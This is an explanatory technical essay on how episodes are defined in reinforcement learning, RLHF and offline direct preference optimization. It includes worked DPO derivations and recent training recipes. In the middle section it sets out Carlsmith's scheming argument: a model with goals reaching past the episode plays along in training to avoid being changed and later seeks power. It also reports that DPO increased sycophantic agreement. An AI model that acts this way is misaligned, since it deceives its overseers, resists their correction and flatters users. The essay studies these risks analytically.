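# What Counts as an Episode in Offline Direct Preference Optimization

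## Episodes in reinforcement learning and why their boundaries matter

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model toward text people prefer. It uses a fixed set of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a labeler (a person, another model or a program) has marked as better. DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. Reinforcement learning usually divides this activity into episodes, stretches of interaction with a beginning and an end.

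The episode also matters in arguments about AI safety. One worry, known as scheming, is that a model might behave well during training because good behavior helps it gain power later. Such a model has goals that concern what happens after the episode ends. To judge whether DPO could produce one, we first need to define an episode in DPO, which is harder than it seems.

### The vocabulary, with a game of chess

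*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that exchange signals step by step. When a program learns chess by playing, the program is the agent and its opponent is part of the environment. The *state* is the information the program has about its situation, here the position on the board. Strictly, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so it must also record whether each side may still castle. An *action* is a move. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

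The *reward* is a single number that arrives after each action. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for winning at chess, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They warn against adding rewards for capturing pieces, since the program might then find a way to capture pieces even if it loses the game.

Play produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, which is a *trajectory*. Checkmate or a draw brings the program to a *terminal state*. A *reset* then puts the pieces back on their starting squares, and the next game begins independently of how the last one ended. One *episode* runs from the starting position to the terminal state. What the program learns to maximize is the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards from the present step up to the final step $T$:

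$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

When each chess game is an episode, a queen sacrifice on move 20 that forces mate on move 30 gets full credit for the win, even though the moves in between earned no reward. But a slow defense that wears out a human opponent and makes tomorrow's game easier gets no credit for tomorrow's game. Sutton and Barto formalize this by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever, so nothing after the game adds to the return.

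Chess has obvious episode boundaries, but in other tasks the designer has to choose them. In Sutton and Barto's example, a cart moves along a track and has to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls. The designer can also treat balancing as one endless task with no episodes, with a reward of −1 at each fall and a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. Under either description, the best policy keeps the pole up as long as possible.

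The boundary has a precise place in the arithmetic of learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, write out the policy gradient, the direction in which to move a model's parameters $\theta$ so that expected reward rises. Without discounting it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\left(\sum_{t'=t}^{H} r(s_{t'}, a_{t'}) - b(s_t)\right)\right]$$

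Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $H$ is its last step, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the return expected from that state. An action becomes more probable if the rewards from that point on add up to more than the baseline, and less probable if they add up to less. The inner sum stops at $H$, so the end of the episode determines which rewards count. The subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the trajectories come from the policy being trained, so the program has to play in order to learn. A trajectory sampled this way during training is called a *rollout*.

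### Learning from games that someone else played

A program that learns only from games played with its current policy learns *on-policy*. *Off-policy* learning uses games that a different policy played, perhaps an earlier version of the program or a human expert. Because that policy chose moves with different probabilities, a common correction, as Sutton and Barto explain, is to multiply each recorded return by the ratio of the probability that the learner's policy would make that sequence of moves to the probability that the original policy would. If the learner was ten times as likely to play that way, the return is multiplied by ten. The ratio covers only the moves up to the end of the recorded game, so the episode boundaries stay the same even though a different policy played the game.

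*Offline* learning is stricter. Levine and colleagues note that in the usual off-policy setting, each new version of the policy keeps collecting experience and adding it to the stored data. In offline reinforcement learning, the data is collected once, before training, and the policy doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. The data can come from almost any source; *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents.

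Offline reinforcement learning still has episodes, but they are all recorded before training begins. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines the dataset as a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and indexed by its trajectory and its time step within that trajectory. The chess equivalent is an archive of master games, where every game has a first position, a last position and a result.

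Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect of that absence with a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state but still errs at some small rate $\epsilon$ on similar states. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best general bound on its expected mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can also act for itself and receive the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, the bounds for a 40-move game and a 1% error rate are 16 mistakes and 0.4 mistakes. A mistake on move 5 can lead to a position that no master ever reached, and the archive has no example of what to do there because it records the consequences of the masters' actions, not the learner's.

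### Where the rollout occurs in RLHF

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores answers to arbitrary questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for Atari games and simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The best-known early use of RLHF for general instruction-following is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations that people had written. The preference-based training that followed has three steps.

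1. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT they ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time, and every ranking yields all the pairs it contains, so between 6 and 36.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) raises or lowers their probability accordingly.

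The second step rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other one, the reward model $r$ minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeler prefers either response; a lead of one point means about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

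The rollout occurs in the third step, where *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is unusually explicit about the episode. The environment is a "bandit" (a task with one choice followed by one payoff). It presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode, so each episode is one prompt and one response. A penalty, scaled by a coefficient $\beta$, discourages drift from the model that training started from. It depends on how much more probable the response has become than it was under that starting model.

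The responses in the first step also came from a model. For InstructGPT, most came from models trained on demonstrations, and some from models already trained with PPO. But the second step updates only the reward model. Only the third step updates the policy, using responses the policy has just generated. Some versions of the procedure run in a loop, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes. The current policy samples rollouts, labelers compare pieces of them, the reward model is refitted to the comparisons, and the policy is trained against it. In these versions, the labelers also compare fresh rollouts.

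The items labelers compare need not be episodes, though it's easy to assume they must be from InstructGPT, where labelers compare whole responses and each response is an episode. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, cut from much longer runs, and then trained the agent to maximize predicted reward summed over time.

### The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode

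So far, "episode" has meant whatever a task's designer says it means. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode*. Developers pick a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's interaction with a user, call it an episode, and give reward at the end of it.

His second concept is about what training does, whatever the developers call it. The *incentivized episode* is the span after an action that training, in his words, "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". What fixes its length is a causal question: which consequences of the action can affect the gradients, the adjustments that training applies to the model's parameters? Suppose a model acts, the action brings in some gold coins a few minutes later, and the next adjustment depends on how many coins came in. The coins then lie within the incentivized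 episode. Consequences that arrive too late to influence any adjustment lie outside it. If a training run begins on January 1 and ends on July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no adjustment ever depended on anything later. It may well be much shorter. (Carlsmith counts only consequences that have really occurred, not a supervisor's predictions of them, and at least one reader has objected that the whole concept is confused.)

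Developers tend to choose intuitive episodes that match the incentivized ones, for instance by resetting the environment in between, but the match isn't guaranteed. Carlsmith's test case is a prisoner's dilemma played across days, with each day treated as an episode. Each day an agent can take +1 reward for itself, or take nothing and give +10 to the agent of the following day. Taking always earns one more point within a given day, but over many days an agent that always gives earns about ten times as much. Whether training teaches the agent to give depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), which Carlsmith reports, simple policy-gradient methods learned to take. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, sometimes learned to give, even though the experimenters had set it to ignore reward on later days. Of five Q-learning agents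 in one plot, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent that usually gives also usually receives the +10 from the day before, so its running estimate credits today's giving with reward that came from giving yesterday.

In ordinary pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Carlsmith argues that calling each prediction an episode would be misleading about how far ahead training pushes the model to look, because the usual architecture also rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones. Selecting among trained agents can have a similar effect. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game, there is some pressure to sacrifice early games for the last one, even if the developers call each game an episode. Carlsmith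 advises examining the details of the training process and running experiments rather than trusting the label.

### Goals that reach past the end

A *beyond-episode goal* concerns consequences after the end of the incentivized episode. Training could produce such a goal even though, by definition, those consequences don't affect the gradients. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "get gold coins over all time". If the best way to serve either goal during those ten minutes is to grab every coin in sight, models with either goal collect the same coins and receive the same reward, so the gradients don't push the model toward one goal over the other. Which goal it learns then depends on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to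 represent.

The two goals lead to different behavior when a model can give up coins during the episode to get more later. Suppose it could use three of its ten minutes to build a mine that produces coins an hour later. A model that wants coins over all time builds the mine and has fewer coins at the ten-minute mark, so training discourages it from doing that again. The main reason to doubt that such goals will arise or last is that training never directly favors them and works against them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Carlsmith adds that developers can deliberately offer such trades and train against the models that accept.

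On the other side, he argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve math problems in five minutes may have the goal of solving the problem, with no five-minute limit attached. The incentivized episode is also a stretch of calendar time, whereas a model early in training may track tokens or simulated steps, if it tracks time at all. A goal that stopped exactly at the episode's boundary would therefore need explaining. He draws an analogy, with reservations, to humans, a few of whom care about the next trillion years even though evolution never selected for that.

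Offering the model a trade works less well once it has what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, which roughly means that it understands it is a model in training and how that training works. The model that wants coins over all time now has a reason to turn down the mine. If it builds the mine, training will change its goal, and a model with a different goal won't keep gathering coins for all time. So it collects its coins like any short-term model, gets full reward, and waits. If its plan also involves gaining power for itself or for other AI systems, Carlsmith calls this scheming. His definition requires the pursuit of power, so it excludes a model that earns high reward because it wants its developers to get raises, even though that model also has an ulterior motive.

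This argument is about which goals training could allow, and it doesn't show that any existing model has such a goal. Training directly corrects a goal that neglects reward inside the incentivized episode, but it corrects a goal about what happens outside the episode only if that goal affects behavior inside it. We therefore need to know where a training method's incentivized episode ends to judge how exposed the method is to this problem.

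PPO on single responses has a natural candidate for an episode, because the model writes a response, receives a score and has its parameters updated based on that score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that PPO trains on responses generated by the current policy, while DPO trains directly on static preference data generated in advance, with no reward model and no sampling from the policy. DPO's loss uses the probabilities that the model assigns to two finished responses. Even the recorded episodes of offline reinforcement learning are a poor fit, since they include a reward for each step, while a preference pair records only which response someone preferred. A developer may still call each response or each conversation an episode, but DPO training has no rollout to mark its start and no computed reward to mark its end, so it is unclear what in the training process the name would refer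 to.

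## What the DPO loss computes from a fixed preference pair

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train a language model on preference pairs without RLHF's separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. They start from the objective that RLHF maximizes, which averages over responses the model generates, and rearrange it into a loss that needs only stored responses.

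### From rewards to preferences

The derivation begins with the assumption behind RLHF's reward model, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ stands for "preferred to" and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Nobody observes $r$. It is a hypothetical score that would account for the labels, and it imposes a consistency that real labelers may not have. If they choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time.

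### The objective and its exact solution

RLHF then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, but the responses $y$ come from the policy. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model usually produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of divergence.

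PPO approaches this maximum by trial and error, but the problem also has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by the partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response earns 0.3 more reward than another and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the better response against the worse one are $e^3$, or about 20, times higher under the optimal policy than under the reference model.

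To see why this is the optimum, substitute $\pi_r$ into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_r$.

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about $10^{53}$ responses of just ten tokens, so although the formula describes the best policy, nobody can use it directly to calculate that policy's probabilities.

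### How the partition function cancels

Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to one response. The second is still intractable, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

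$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

This equation connects preferences to a policy with no separate reward. Training replaces the unknown $\pi_r$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward of a response, written $\hat{r}_\theta(x, y)$. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

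$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. This shared form does not imply that the implicit reward behaves like a reward outside the stored pairs.

The important difference between the RLHF objective and the DPO loss is where the responses come from. In the RLHF objective, the subscript $y \sim \pi$ on the expectation means that the policy has to generate the responses, so estimating the objective requires rollouts. The DPO loss takes both responses from $\mathcal{D}$, which now holds complete preference pairs, so it can be computed without a rollout.

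Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping $Z(x)$ doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Exactly one function in each family of such functions has the form $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The proof doesn't guarantee that a finite set of pairs is enough to identify the right reward function.

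### One update in numbers

The gradient of the loss tells us how a pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the last bracket gives the direction of the update, toward a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The $\sigma$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

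This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use, and a pair partway through training. The model being trained now gives the preferred response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, so its log-ratio is +2. It gives the rejected response about 37% of its reference probability, so that log-ratio is −1. The loss is then calculated as follows.

1. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-1) = -0.1$.
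2. The margin between them is $0.2 - (-0.1) = 0.3$.
3. The modeled probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$.
4. The loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$.
5. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.426$, or about 0.043 after multiplying by $\beta$.

At the first update, the policy and the reference model are usually identical. Both log-ratios are then 0, the modeled preference is 50%, the loss is about 0.693 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the texts contain and however strongly the labeler felt. If the example pair's labels were swapped, the margin would be −0.3, the loss would rise to 0.854, the weight would be 0.574, and the update would push in the opposite direction.

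A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarization, the same log-ratios of +2 and −1 give a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 0.182. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would produce the same loss, even though both responses would then be less probable than under the reference model.

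Weighting the pairs by the implicit reward helps keep the model's output meaningful. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight for comparison, and only raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, the model produced mostly meaningless summaries of Reddit posts, including one that repeated the word "when" over and over.

The DPO gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by a number computed from the preference label and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two texts. In the policy gradient from reinforcement learning, that number comes from the rewards collected between an action and the end of the episode. DPO doesn't sum over later time steps, so it doesn't need an episode end to tell it where to stop summing.

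### What goes into an update, and what doesn't

Rafailov and colleagues give the loss as a short piece of code. Its inputs are the log-probabilities of the responses under the policy and the reference model, the positions of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, and $\beta$. Each pair therefore supplies four log-probabilities. The label determines only which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$.

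To compute a response's log-probability, the model processes the prompt and the stored response, and calculates at each position in the response the probability of the token that comes next in the stored text. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response. The model never chooses a token, so its own tendencies can't change the text. Because the reference model and the texts are fixed, a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training starts, and store them with the pairs.

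DPO doesn't need a judge during training, because the labeler finished before the first update. The loss also doesn't include the outcome of using a response. If the preferred response explains how to fix a leaking tap, nobody follows the instructions during training, so the update is the same whether or not they would work. If the developer goes through the dataset a second time, the policy's probabilities will have changed, but the texts, labels and reference probabilities will be the same.

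This section describes offline DPO. Online versions generate new text during training. For example, in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), the current policy generates candidate responses and a reward model compares them.

### Who writes the responses

Rafailov and colleagues outline a standard procedure in which the reference model generates both responses and people label them, but their own experiments follow it only loosely.

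| Task | Who wrote the responses | Who labeled them |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing movie reviews | The reference model | A sentiment classifier |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Another model with similar training | People |
| Answering questions in dialogue | An unidentified large language model | People |

For the movie reviews, the reference model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Scoring them with the classifier gave all six possible preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. No SFT model was available for the dialogue task, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses, so that the reference model would at least give reasonable probabilities to that kind of text.

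People only labeled the responses in these experiments, but they could also write them, because a language model assigns a probability to any text and the DPO loss doesn't take who wrote it as an input.

Which model wrote the responses still affects how well training works. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which is about training models to find security vulnerabilities in code, describes sampling pairs from the SFT model as typical for DPO because it keeps the stored text close to what the policy would write. In that paper, the SFT model generates eight candidate responses to each query. Such pairs are on-policy only for the first update, when the policy is still identical to the SFT model that wrote them. Every later update uses text from an older version of the model.

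Developers also reuse one another's pairs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data, made a set of 378,301 pairs that were on-policy for its own small OLMo 2 model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) trained a series of other models on the same pairs, which were off-policy for all of them. The DPO loss needed no modification because it doesn't use the probabilities that the original model assigned to the text it generated. An importance-sampling correction of the kind used in reinforcement learning would have needed those probabilities.

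### Two recent recipes

A model may have little to do with its own preference data, as Ai2's Olmo 3 shows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training after pretraining for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which programs or model judges score the model's answers. DPO is therefore the only stage of preference training without rollouts, while the reinforcement learning stage uses many.

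For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected 200,000 prompts and had two of Alibaba's models, rather than Olmo 3, answer each one. Ai2 always labeled the response from Qwen 3 32B as preferred and the one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as rejected, without comparing the two. It filtered the preferred responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models' identities, but left the rejected ones unfiltered, on the theory that a bad response can still provide a useful contrast.

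This follows from delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters, not how good either one is. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on Qwen 3 32B's responses made Olmo 3 worse, whereas DPO on pairs that contrasted those responses with weaker ones made it better. For the 7B model, the average score across ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning raised the SFT model to 71.9 and the DPO model to 74.1. These averages come from single runs, so the smaller gaps could partly be noise.

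The DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, is more varied. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides it into 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The paper also reports that, as a side effect of DPO, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone. So a model can pick up dispositions from pairs it did not write.

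*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 Think pairs for DPO after SFT, so its model learned from text that Alibaba's models wrote and Ai2 paired up. At first, its benchmark accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. The same recipe caused no such drop in a model whose network, unlike Instella-MoE's, wasn't divided into specialized parts. The developers noted that they had configured the mechanisms that balance work among those parts for earlier stages with higher learning rates (larger parameter updates), so they turned these mechanisms off during DPO.

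LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese open models, follows the original outline much more closely. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) made DPO the last stage of training, directly after SFT. The SFT model generated four responses to each prompt, and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. It scored responses to most prompts for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and used a separate scale from 1 to 5 for a set of safety prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

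Liu and colleagues kept a helpfulness pair only if the better response scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning that longer answers are better. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8B model. The larger model had a separate set of 144,131 pairs, made from its own responses. They trained with $\beta = 0.5$ and went through the pairs twice.

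The judge's scores determine which pairs enter the dataset, but the DPO loss doesn't include them. A pair scored 9 and 3 gets the same kind of label as a pair scored 8 and 6.

The two recipes differ in who wrote the responses and how the responses were labeled, but in both, the developers had the complete dataset before the first DPO update. LLM-jp-4 is the better test case for arguments about episodes because its own SFT model generated the responses and a judge scored them. This process closely resembles a rollout, but it happened before DPO began.

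DPO is probably less central at the frontier than in open models of this size. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026), who both worked on Olmo 3, describe SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning as the standard open recipe of 2024. Their summaries of 2026 recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, mention no DPO stage. Most of these recipes rely on reinforcement learning, or on training one model, using text it generates, to match several specialists. The summaries are brief and could have left out a DPO stage, so this is weak evidence at best.

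### Other offline losses

Several other losses train on stored preferences. The best known are identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), simple preference optimization (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Their basic offline forms compare with DPO as follows.

| Loss | Needs pairs? | Needs a reference model? | Needs sampling during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
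| DPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| KTO | No | Yes | No |
| SimPO | Yes | No | No |
| ORPO | Yes | No | No |

KTO works with single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up. ORPO needs no reference model because, as *From SFT to RL* explains, it combines SFT and preference optimization in one objective. A separate teacher model typically writes the responses for ORPO.

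Switching to another of these losses therefore doesn't reintroduce the rollout. Offline preference training doesn't require pairs either, since KTO works without them. All five losses require a stored response and its probability under the current policy, so the response is the most obvious candidate for what might count as an episode in DPO.

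## The unit being compared: token, response or whole conversation

A preference label applies to a stretch of text, and that stretch is the first candidate for an episode in DPO. In the standard method, it begins after the prompt and ends at the end-of-sequence token, a special token that marks where the response stops. Researchers treat this stretch either as a single action or as a sequence of actions, one per token. The DPO loss is the same either way, but only the token-level reading includes later steps within the response, which makes it possible for an early token to get credit for a later token's contribution.

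### One action or many

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by treating the whole response as a single action and the task as a bandit problem, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. More precisely, the task is a *contextual bandit*, because the reward for each action depends on the context, here the prompt. The episode has only one step, so the action's long-term value is just its reward, and there is no credit to divide among steps.

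A year later, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derived DPO again with tokens as the actions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The episode runs from the prompt to the end-of-sequence token, whereas the bandit reading treats the whole response as a single action.

RLHF with PPO already used both the response and the token as units. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that the reward model scores the whole response, but PPO optimizes it token by token. The score comes at the last token, while the penalty for diverging from the reference model applies at every token.

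The token derivation needs one new quantity, $V^*(s)$, the value of a piece of unfinished text. It is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there to the end of the response, minus the penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from the reference model along the way. At each token, the best policy then has the same form as DPO's best policy for whole responses:

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

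A token becomes more probable than under the reference model if its reward plus the value of the resulting text exceeds $V^*(s_t)$, the value of the text before it. Subtracting $V^*(s_t)$ makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, as $Z(x)$ did for whole responses in the original derivation.

1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives, for each token,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

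2. Now add this up over all $T$ tokens of the response. Each intermediate value appears twice, with a plus sign at the token that leads to that text and a minus sign at the token that follows it. These pairs cancel (a telescoping sum), and only the first and last values remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

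3. No reward comes after the end-of-sequence token, so $V^*(s_T) = 0$.
4. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference in total reward between the two responses. Both start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did.
5. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so what remains is the ordinary DPO loss.

The argument depends on three conditions. The two responses must start from the same state, or a difference between two starting values stays in the equation. Each response must end in a terminal state. If a length limit cuts a response off, the unfinished text may still have some value, and that value doesn't cancel. Transitions must also be deterministic, meaning that a state and an action always lead to the same next state. Single responses meet this condition because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, but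 conversations don't, because the user can reply to the same message in different ways.

Both readings end the episode at the end-of-sequence token. They differ only in whether they divide the episode into steps.

### Which token earned the preference?

Suppose labelers care only about the finished text, so every token before the last has a reward of zero. A token's log-ratio, times $\beta$, is then the change in value the token causes. Suppose a three-token response begins from a prompt with a value of 2, the value is 3 after the first token and 1 after the second, and the finished response gets a reward of 1.5. The three tokens get $3 - 2 = 1$, $1 - 3 = -2$ and $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. Their sum is −0.5, which is the final reward minus the value of the prompt. The second token, which was the mistake, has the lowest number even though the only reward came at the end.

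It would be remarkable if a model trained only on labels for whole responses learned to assign credit to individual tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and colored every token by its log-ratio. The false salary and job title both stood out, even though one error came after the other, while the other tokens' values hardly changed. In two more examples from the appendix, the tokens that stood out were an invented "busted knee" and an iPhone that didn't belong in the summary. These are a few hand-picked cases with no error rate, and the researchers call for a larger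 study.

If the token reading is right, searching for the most probable text under the best policy amounts to searching for the text with the highest reward, after the penalty. In their second experiment, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search, a standard way to look for probable text that keeps several of the most probable partial responses at every step instead of only one. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as judge, a search with five beams raised the rate at which the model's summaries beat the preferred summaries in the dataset by 10 to 15% compared with a single beam. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The researchers interpret this as what happens when a search exploits the errors in a learned reward.

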